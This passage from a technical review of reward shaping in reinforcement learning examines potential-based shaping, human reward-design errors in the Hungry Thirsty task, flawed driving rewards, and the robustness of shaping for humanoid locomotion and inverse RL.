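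This algorithm uses the guess Ṽ in the bonus and the cap rather than simply adding it to the reward, and it needs a table of visit counts to do so. The theorem therefore shows that the information in a hint can save a lot of exploration, but not that adding a distance bonus to the reward for PPO will save as much. The guesses in the experiments also came from the correct answer, which a designer wouldn't have.

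### Using a hint to look less far ahead

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explain why adding a potential may not produce the expected gain. When the potential is V*, the next reward is enough to choose the best action. An ordinary learner doesn't have this information, so it still estimates returns over the full discounted future and explores to find the long-term effects of its actions.

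Their method shortens the agent's horizon and uses the hint to stand in for the missing future. Given a guess h(s) at each state's value and a number λ between 0 and 1, the agent trains with

reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s')  
discount factor: λγ

At λ = 1 this is the original task, and at λ = 0 only the next reward counts. In the corridor with h = V* and λ = 0, an agent in the far cell gets 0.81 for stepping toward the goal and 0 for entering the dead end, so it can choose correctly without looking further ahead. If h is instead the negative distance to the goal, with zero at both ends, stepping toward the goal earns −1.8 and entering the dead end still earns 0, so the agent learns to end the run in the wrong place. To limit this harm, Cheng and colleagues raise λ toward 1 during training, so that the agent eventually learns the original task.

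Cheng and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robot tasks with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous movements, and repeated each test with 30 random seeds. The method learned faster than the unmodified algorithm on all five tasks, though the gain on one was minor and on another it may have settled on a worse policy. Potential-based shaping with the same guesses did worse than training on the original reward. They attribute this partly to shaping not shortening the horizon, as their method does, and partly to the algorithm's sensitivity to the size of its rewards, which shaping changes.

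The comparison slightly favours their method because they tuned its λ schedule for each task, whereas the shaped agents used a learning rate and discount factor tuned for the original reward. The comparison is still good evidence that an engineer can't add a potential to a well-tuned system and assume that training will speed up.

### Why a perfect potential can fail

*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) presents a proof that the V* potential is "optimal for credit assignment and learning efficiency" because it exposes every mistake immediately, as in the corridor example.

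Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shaping with the V* potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. They used it to train a Q-learning agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The agent learned quickly when its initial Q-values were all zero, but when they were all −1 or all 1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

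This happens because the effect of a reward depends on the agent's existing estimates. If every estimate starts at Q₀, trying an action for the first time raises its estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 for arrival and Q₀ = −1, that threshold is −0.05. Near the starting corner, V* is only about 0.09, so a step in the wrong direction gets a shaped reward of about −0.009. This is above the threshold, so the step's estimate rises and the agent keeps repeating it.

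With Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.05, and no move toward or away from the goal earns that much. Even the best action looks worse after the agent tries it, so the agent switches to untried actions and has to go through all of them many times. Using a fixed potential has the same effect as adding it to the initial estimates, so using V* as the potential gives the agent a correct starting table only if the estimates would otherwise start at zero. Zou and colleagues' proof covers the rewards but not the initial estimates.

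Another problem is that discounting can give progress a negative shaping reward. With a positive potential, this happens when the improvement is smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ, which is about 1.01 for γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 100. Moving to a state with a potential of 101 therefore earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. Staying in place earns −1, so the actions are still in the right order, but an agent whose untried actions all have estimates of zero will rate this move below the ones it hasn't tried. With a negative potential, moving to a worse state can earn a positive shaping reward. For example, moving from −100 to −101 earns +0.01.

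Making the potential larger doesn't help, because the limit grows with it. A larger potential also makes reaching the goal look bad. If reaching the goal earns 1 and the state before it has a potential of 100, the last step earns 1 − 100 = −99 after shaping.

Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch between the rewards and the initial estimates by adding a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every state except those where a run ends. This adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the run. The mismatch cancels when b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial estimate and r is the task's usual reward per step. In grid tests with a reward only at the goal and initial estimates of −1, 0 or 1, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when b had the value given by this formula.

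The drawback appears at the end of a run, where the potential must be zero. Suppose the agent gets −1 per step, γ is 0.95 and the initial estimates are zero. The formula gives b = 1, which lowers all other potentials by 20. The agent then earns an extra 20 as soon as a run ends, whether it has reached the goal or run out of time. In the grid tests with this reward, some agents learned quickly, while others kept returning to a state where an earlier run had timed out.

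The constant b also mattered for neural networks. Müller and Kudenko trained DQN agents to balance a pole on a cart, with a reward of 1 per step and a potential based on the pole's angle. When b was zero or negative, the agents learned faster than unshaped ones. When b was positive, their scores stayed close to zero. At γ = 0.99, b = 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so an agent immediately gets a reward of about 100 for letting the pole fall. Balancing still has the higher return in the long run, as the theorem guarantees, but the agents did not learn to do it.

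### Learning from failed attempts instead

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI provided some of the best-known evidence against using shaping to speed up learning. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), they found a way to learn from sparse rewards without adding shaping rewards. They compare it to a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

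The agent in this method receives a goal along with the state, so one policy can learn to reach many goals. After each run, the software stores every step with its original goal and again with a different goal, such as the position where the object ended up. It recalculates the reward for the new goal, so a run that failed to reach the original goal counts as a success for the new one. The learning algorithm must be able to use experience gathered while pursuing another goal, as DQN can.

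The first test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" used a string of bits. Each action flipped one bit, and the agent received −1 per step until the string matched a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent that explores at random will almost never succeed. DQN alone solved the task for up to 13 bits, and DQN with hindsight replay solved it for up to 50. An agent can also solve this toy problem with a reward based on distance from the target.

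Reward shaping did not solve the three tasks that Andrychowicz and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. With a reward only for success, the DDPG algorithm failed at all three, but with hindsight replay it solved them almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the success reward with rewards based on the object's distance from the target. DDPG failed at all three tasks with every version they tried, even with hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object did not help.

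They suggested two reasons. First, a reward for being close differs from the success condition, which is that the object ends within a set distance of the target. Second, the distance reward penalises an agent for moving the box the wrong way, which an untrained agent often does, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

These results are weaker evidence against shaping than they first appear. The distance rewards replaced the success signal, so the experiment didn't test potential-based hints added to a correct reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues also noted that successful systems for similar tasks used more complicated rewards. Hindsight replay relies on prior knowledge too, since the designer has to specify what counts as a goal and how to check whether a state satisfies it. The experiment did show that an obvious distance reward can be worse than no hint, and that better use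 of experience can sometimes replace shaping.

### Recent comparisons and potentials that learn

More recent experiments generally favour dense rewards, though sometimes only for speed. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two rewards for an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. Both give 100 for reaching the target. The sparse version otherwise gives −1 per step, while the dense one also scores the direction and size of each turn. Over five training runs per reward, the sparse-reward agents learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end. A designer with a fast simulator might reasonably skip the dense reward here.

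Hand-written rewards can also help a system that already generates its own. *SLOPE* (2026) presents a potential-based method for agents that learn a model of their environment. The method performed much better when the designers divided the task into stages and added a reward for each stage. Two generic potentials meant to encourage exploration worked reasonably well on simple tasks, such as poking a cube, but much worse on harder ones.

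*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) tests dense rewards learned from recorded runs. Even when the recordings came from random behaviour, agents trained on the learned rewards did better than agents trained on delayed rewards in seven of thirteen combinations of task and algorithm, about equally well in four, and worse in two. When the recordings included some near-expert runs, the agents came fairly close to those trained on the environment's own immediate rewards in ten of the thirteen.

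The potential can also come from the agent's own value estimates, which improve during training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets the potential to a constant η times the agent's current estimate of each state's value. This requires no knowledge of the task and means changing one line of code.

The corridor shows how shaping can speed up learning. Suppose the agent has reached the goal once and now estimates the value of the cell beside it at 0.1, with all other estimates still at zero. When the agent next steps into that cell from the middle, ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0.9 moves the middle cell's estimate toward 0.09. With η = 2, shaping adds another 0.18, making the target 0.27. Shaping therefore spreads value from the goal back through the corridor more strongly, along with any error in the estimates.

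Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the estimates converge and the best actions stay the same if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In tests on 40 Atari games, the best overall setting was close to 2, roughly 400 times that limit. The method learned faster than the unshaped baseline, but the proof doesn't explain the faster learning because it doesn't cover any of the settings that worked.

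Their comparison for individual games also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. For each game, they trained with six nonzero values of η, five runs per value, and compared the best value with a single unshaped baseline. With six values to choose from, one will often beat the baseline by luck. The combined results over all 40 games are more convincing because a single value did well across them. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between a shaping reward's rate of change and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem.

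## Do experts' hand-shaped rewards express the task they intend?

Experiments on learning speed and theorems about hints both start from a reward that somebody has already written. Few researchers have studied how well people write those rewards. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning each wrote a reward for a small task. Fewer than half of the rewards still led to the right behaviour in the hardest layout of the task.

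### A task with four reward numbers

The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a small grid that has some walls, with food in one random corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move to a neighbouring cell, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the step before. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

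The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't directly add to this number, but an agent that never drinks soon becomes unable to eat. The best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise go to the food and eat.

The designer chooses four numbers, which Booth and colleagues write in a fixed order:

- the reward for being hungry and thirsty
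- the reward for being hungry but not thirsty
- the reward for being thirsty but not hungry
- the reward for being neither

The task metric can be written in this format as [0, 0, 1, 1], and every algorithm in the study could learn from it. This makes shaped rewards easy to check. A shaped reward is valid if its best policy scores as well on the task metric as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1].

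Shaping can still help here. Singh, Lewis and Barto, who introduced the task in 2009, found that the rewards [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5] worked best in a version that never ends. The penalty for being hungry is slightly smaller when the agent isn't thirsty, which encourages it to drink, but it can't accumulate reward by staying at the water.

### Rewards that suit one learner

Before studying people, Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works for one learner also works for others. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 combinations of the four numbers, ten times each, and ranked the combinations by how many steps the agents spent not hungry over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the combinations again.

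They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants in the later study had written: Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a variant of DQN) and A2C (which adjusts a policy directly, as PPO does). Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if reversed and about 0 if unrelated.

| Comparison | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
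| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Booth and colleagues call the underlying problem reward overfitting. A reward is overfit to a training set-up (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if another reward does worse in that set-up but better across the wider range of set-ups.

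For example, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] were non-hungry for an average of about 94,000 of 400,000 steps at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. These averages come from 1,000 further training runs, so chance can't explain the difference.

Chance may explain some of the low correlations, though, because random variation between runs pushes tau toward zero. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN averaged 232,055 non-hungry steps in the original ten runs and A2C averaged 107. In 30 further runs, the gap was smaller but still large, with DDQN averaging about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000.

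Changing the discount factor can also change the best policy, as it did in the corridor. At γ = 0.5, a reward nine steps away is worth about 1/500 of an immediate one. A low correlation between discount factors therefore doesn't always mean that one learner did better on the same problem.

Overfitting also affects research on algorithms. Suppose a team tunes a reward until its new algorithm works well, then removes one component of the algorithm and sees performance drop. The drop may mean that the component is useful, or only that the reward suits the complete algorithm. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the unshaped [0, 0, 1, 1].

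### Thirty designers with an hour each

The 30 participants, from four American research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. The first 12 used a 6-by-6 grid and struggled, so the experimenters gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid.

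Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward, using the participant's discount factor, so slow or unlucky training could not affect the result. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible.

All but one of the participants shaped the reward, so at least 15 of the 16 people whose rewards failed in the hardest layout had moved away from a reward that already expressed the task. This shows how easily shaping goes wrong, but the participants had reason to try it. Shaping can speed up learning, and the ten people whose agents achieved the most non-hungry steps would win $10 each.

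Some participants may never have seen the hardest layouts, where food and water are in opposite corners. Food and water moved each time a participant trained a new agent, and a third of the possible layouts put them in opposite corners. Someone who trained only three agents therefore had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward these participants had tried. Fifteen participants had rejected a reward that, with at least one algorithm, beat their final choice by at least 20,000 non-hungry steps, or about four per run. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 138,092 non-hungry steps with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031. The second reward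 is close to the first multiplied by 100, so scale may explain much of the difference.

This measure is looser than the definition of overfitting because it doesn't require the final reward to have been better in the participant's own set-up, so it also counts people who chose badly. There were also several comparisons for each final reward, and a rejected reward could win one of them by luck.

The study used a small gridworld and mostly student participants, so it can't provide an error rate for professional engineers. Engineers have more experience and more than an hour to work, but their tasks are harder and they usually have no correct reward to start from. The study also had no comparison group that used potential-based shaping or specified the task in another way, such as by comparing behaviours. It shows that trained people make these mistakes, but not that another method would have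 prevented them.

### Scoring states one at a time

Participants thought aloud as they worked, which helped Booth and colleagues find a common cause of the invalid rewards. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was and gave it a matching number. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

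A rough calculation for the hardest 4-by-4 layout, where food and water are nine steps apart, shows why. If the agent starts at the water and reaches the food before it gets thirsty, it eats ten times on average and becomes thirsty on the last.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating without thirst | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Becoming thirsty after the last meal | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
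| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

If constant drinking prevents thirst, staying at the water for the same 29 steps earns 8.7, more than three times as much. The agent also has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty, so the average trip earns less than the table shows.

Participant P23 noticed this danger, warning that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet P23's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], gave 0.5 for that state. With food three steps from the water, a successful trip earns about 11.4 and drinking throughout earns 8.5. At nine steps, the trip earns about 14.1 and drinking earns 14.5. This matches the finding that P23's reward was valid in the easy layouts but not in the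 hardest ones.

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends choosing rewards whose sum has a clear meaning. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, its undiscounted return is minus the number of steps it took. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the return is the number of non-hungry steps. The sum of P25's rewards has no such clear meaning, even though each reward seemed reasonable on its own.

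### Published rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards used in published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. They proposed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

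| Check | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a style of driving, with no assurance that this leaves the best policies unchanged? |
| Order of preference | When people agree that one drive is better than another, does the better drive earn more? |
| Risk tolerance | How often can a car crash and still earn more than a parked car? |
| Loopholes | Do trained policies earn reward for undesirable behaviour? |
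| Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something that matters, such as passenger comfort? |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? |
| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward to make the agent perform better? |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end a run? |

They judged that at least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Some rewards encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane or overtake other vehicles, and one penalised changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

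Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaping. None of these eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policies. Eight research teams described their design process, and all of them had tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent's behaviour satisfied them. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

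The check on the order of preference needs only simple arithmetic. Knox and colleagues applied it to the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. The car earns 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It loses 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for moving fully onto the pavement or into the other lane. On a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h, three possible drives earn:

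- crashing halfway, after leaving the lane: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501
- staying parked: 0
- completing the route: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

Crashing halfway therefore earns far more reward than staying parked. The crash penalty would have to exceed 501 to reverse that order.

Knox and colleagues could compare crashing with staying parked for nine rewards, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven came from a racing game, where a crash matters less. The other two gave parking a higher return than a guaranteed crash, but driving still beat parking at high crash rates. One of these, for crossing an intersection, gives −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying parked and 0.8 for a successful crossing, so driving beats parking as long as the car makes more than about five successful crossings per crash. Even under the stricter of the two, driving beat parking at crash rates up to about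 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

In the CARLA example, a completed trip still earns the most reward, so a perfect driver would have no reason to crash. But a policy in training is imperfect, and the reward determines whether it should take a risk or stay parked. The fault also lies in the size of the collision penalty, not in a misleading hint.

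Designers can have reason to keep that penalty low, because an agent that still drives badly may respond to a heavy one by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the correct penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and gradually raising it to that value. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later review of driving research, still concludes that researchers pay too little attention to reward design.

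### Would better practice catch these faults?

Defenders of shaping can reply that these are examples of careless design, and that potential-based shaping and testing against the task metric would catch them. In Hungry Thirsty, potential-based shaping would have fixed P25's mistake without changing any of the four numbers, because P25 had scored how good each state was, which is what a potential does. If P25 had kept [0, 0, 1, 1] as the reward and used [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] as the potential, staying at the water would have earned 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per step at γ = 0.99, instead of 0.3. With the usual correction at the end of the run, the best policy would have been the same as without shaping.

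That solution works only if the original reward is correct. Driving researchers often don't have a correct reward, so it would not have fixed the CARLA reward. Knox and colleagues tried to write one and had difficulty with the first term, progress toward the destination. If reward is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second taxi.

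Testing catches some faults. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suggest that the designers had already found and removed them by trial and error. But a test can reveal problems only in the conditions it covers, and a reward like P23's would pass every test in the easy layouts. Repeated testing with one algorithm can also overfit the reward to that algorithm, because the designer keeps whichever reward suits it.

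Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn. Knox gives similar advice in the slides, adding that designers should plot both the shaped return and the true return during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the shaping is leading the agent away from the task. Both recommendations allow shaping, as long as the designer keeps it separate from the reward that specifies the task.

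Two later studies tested whether designers do better when they can check a reward before training on it. Both used the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a reward's ranking of examples of behaviour with a person's. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It ranges from −1 to 1.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the score with a driving reward that gives 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, more than a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. If the reward's ranking matches people's on the other five of the six pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score when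 the behaviours being compared start under the same conditions and run without a cut-off.

In their experiment, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Looking at the rewards alone, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. When they also saw the score, they chose correctly 93% of the time. However, the score was easy to obtain in this experiment because the "expert" ranking came directly from the task metric.

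In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners with advanced degrees to adjust eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and each clip's return under their current weights. Six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on this group's final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

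The second group averaged 20% with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which implies that one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four failed almost completely. The comparison is therefore fragile, but it suggests that giving designers the information to check a reward may not be enough if they have to combine that information themselves. People who saw the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it, so it didn't save much work. Neither group trained agents during the session, so the study did not compare the score with ordinary trial and error.

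The score also depends on having enough examples. Muslimani and colleagues found in the 2025 study that 12 well-chosen examples were enough for Hungry Thirsty. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the score in a racing simulator and found that it predicted success reliably only after the researchers had collected enough preferences. In their main experiments, they collected only ten per round for at most four rounds, so the score probably helped little there.

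Even a good test can miss a flaw that nobody thought to measure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines hand-written rewards from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot. On the walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reward needed for success, but the two researchers who watched the videos judged all nine unnatural. The team then programmed robots to hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these behaviors earned similar rewards. The rocking robot would fail a test of distance covered, but the hopping one would pass unless the designer had also specified how it should move.

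## Do shaped rewards still work when weights or environments change?

Designers usually tune a reward for one robot in one simulator. The trained policy may depend on the exact weights they chose, and the reward may stop working when the robot or its surroundings change. Potential-based shaping has an advantage over direct shaping in both cases, but some failures have causes unrelated to either form.

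### Changing the weights

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two forms of shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. The policy controlled ten leg joints and had to make the robot run and turn at commanded speeds. The researchers trained it with PPO on 4,096 copies of the robot at once, with random pushes and varying friction. Each training run took about half an hour.

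The baseline reward gave the robot up to 10 per step for matching the commanded velocity and up to 5 for matching the commanded turning rate, with penalties for falls, high torques and jerky movement. Jeon and colleagues added three shaping terms, which scored how upright the torso was, how close the body was to a height of 0.6 metres, and how well the legs were aligned. They either gave the robot these scores at every step (the direct form) or used them as potentials (the potential form).

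They tuned the weights for each form, trained ten times with each reward, and compared the runs by their baseline reward alone.

| Training reward | Variance between runs | Resulting gait |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 2.025 | Legs turned inward, frequent falls in fast turns |
| Baseline and direct shaping | 1.905 | Legs straight, average height 0.596 m |
| Baseline and potential-based shaping | 0.946 | Legs straight, average height 0.639 m |

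All three rewards led to similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. Potential-based shaping led to slightly faster learning and slightly more baseline reward, but Jeon and colleagues call the difference marginal. They put more weight on its lower variance, but a twofold difference could easily arise by chance with only ten runs per reward.

Direct shaping constrained the robot's height more than potential-based shaping did. The designers had guessed at a target of 0.6 metres, and with direct shaping the robot stayed almost exactly at that height. With potential-based shaping, it ran about four centimetres taller.

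A second experiment provides better evidence of robustness. Jeon and colleagues added the shaping terms one at a time and varied each weight from 0.1 to 10 times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping gave similar results across this range. Under direct shaping with large weights, the agents satisfied the shaping term but earned less of the baseline reward. The term for an upright torso hurt performance most, because a running robot has to lean into turns and rock from side to side.

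The weights explain much of this. The tuned direct weight for an upright torso was 5, so at ten times that weight the robot could earn 50 per step for staying upright, compared with 15 for following both commands perfectly. In potential form, a robot that is already upright earns nothing more for staying upright, whatever the weight.

However, Jeon and colleagues did not use the theorem's exact formula. Training was unstable with γ in the shaping term, so they used the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) but kept PPO's discount factor at 0.99. They had run into the problem with small improvements that Müller and Kudenko analyse. The robot acts 100 times a second, so most improvements are small, and at a potential of 0.9 the exact formula penalises any improvement of less than about 0.009.

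As in the corridor, leaving out γ lets the agent keep a small bonus at every step, so shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the best policy. For the upright torso, this bonus is at most 0.01 per step with a potential-based weight of 1, or 0.1 with a weight of 10. The remaining bonus is 500 times smaller than the direct one.

Jeon and colleagues could compare the weights fairly because they left the shaping terms out of the score. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) shows that a score that includes them can be misleading. In its experiments with a four-legged robot, raising the weights for following commands from 5 and 2.5 to 7 and 3.5 increased the total reward from about 116 to about 155. The robot did not follow its commands any better, and the lowest velocity errors came from runs with the smaller weights.

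### Evidence from real robots

Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential-based form where possible, but they tested it only in simulation. In *Integrating Model-Based Footstep Planning with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Legged Locomotion*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Lee, Hong and Kim (2024) trained a policy for the real MIT Humanoid. The robot walked at up to 1.5 metres per second on a treadmill and turned 90 and 180 degrees. The reward used direct terms for body height, heading, tilt and hip position. They did not try the potential-based form, so the result shows only that carefully weighted direct terms can work on this robot.

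More recent results for potential-based shaping are mixed. *MAPL* (2026) tests several kinds of reward with and without this shaping on four locomotion tasks. Shaping helped with the paper's own learned reward, but with rewards written by a language model or learned by another method, training often became unstable or stopped improving early. *MAPL* suggests that those rewards were already poorly structured. If so, converting them into potentials makes them less likely to change the task but doesn't make them better at guiding learning.

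*Beyond Pixels* (2026), which studies real robots handling objects, also reports that plain potential-based shaping can make training unstable. To address this, it divides the task into milestones and adds a bonus for reaching each one. The state includes the number of milestones reached so far, and the bonus comes from a second potential that rises with that number. The original shaping term and the bonus are therefore both potential-based, so the best policies stay the same.

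Designers can also rely less on weights by using fewer reward terms. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), rewards for humanoid robots have often had more than 20 terms. The paper used a much smaller set, based mainly on following commanded speeds, and found it sufficient for two robot models and three learning algorithms. The resulting policies also worked on real robots. The simulator pushed the robots and varied their dynamics during training, so the short reward was not the only reason the policies were robust.

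### Changing the environment

The theorem on potential-based shaping holds for any transition rule, so if the original reward is still correct after the environment changes, a fixed potential cannot make the wrong policy best. A bonus added directly to the reward can, even if it was harmless in the old environment.

For example, the bonus of 0.1 per forward step did no harm in the five-cell corridor at γ = 0.9. Suppose the last step becomes slippery, so an attempt to enter the goal succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends the run with no reward. Without the bonus, the agent should still try from the cell beside the goal, since it can't earn anything otherwise. With the bonus, trying is worth 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44, while stepping back and forth forever is worth about 0.47, so the best policy under the shaped reward no longer attempts the last step.

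If the designer had used the old corridor's V* as a potential, trying would be worth 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and stepping back and forth forever would be worth −1. Trying would be better by 0.4, the same as without shaping, even though the potential no longer matches the true values.

An outdated potential can still slow learning. If a new wall blocks the usual route, the agent will keep earning shaping reward for approaching the wall and will need to explore more to find another way round.

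*SHOES* (2026) describes a case where direct shaping stopped being useful. A four-legged robot first learns to walk with a reward that includes terms for posture and gait, then adapts to changed hardware. In the second stage, the designers set all the shaping terms to zero. The original policy had already learned the habits the terms encouraged, and when the designers kept the terms, the robot learned to stand still or walk too cautiously.

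### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

The guarantee for a fixed potential assumes that the designer knows the original reward. When the designer doesn't, inverse reinforcement learning can be used to infer a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, since they may differ by any potential-based term. These rewards are interchangeable in the environment where the expert acted, but may not be in other environments.

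Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method to deal with this problem. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and trains the agent to make steps that the classifier attributes to the expert. The classifier's estimate that a step came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

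where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent would take action a in state s, and f is a learned score. The agent's reward for the step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The agent and classifier take turns improving until the classifier can do no better than guess.

If f can be any function of the state and action, it ends up equal to the action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. This reward works well in the original environment. In the corridor, it gives 0 for every correct step and between −0.171 and −0.81 for every mistake, the same totals as shaping with V*.

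But a score attached to an action is reliable only while the action keeps having the same effect. Suppose somebody swaps the agent's two commands. The command that used to move the agent toward the goal still earns 0 in every cell, although it now moves the agent away. From the far cell, the agent therefore gets a return of 0 for walking into the dead end and about −1.12 for reaching the goal, so the policy that maximizes this reward is now the worst one for the task.

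A shaping term computed from the states the agent actually enters doesn't have this fault. After the rewiring, the new command for moving toward the goal earns a total reward of 0 at each step, and entering the dead end earns −0.81. The agent has to relearn its commands, but the reward still favours the goal. The same potential is harmful in the learned score because that score still reflects the old effects of the actions. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward like this "entangled" with the dynamics.

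Their solution is to split the learned score into two parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is meant to capture the reward, and h acts as a potential that absorbs the shaping. After training, the designer keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues proved that, in environments without randomness, g matches the true reward and h matches V*, each up to a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the environment's states are sufficiently connected.

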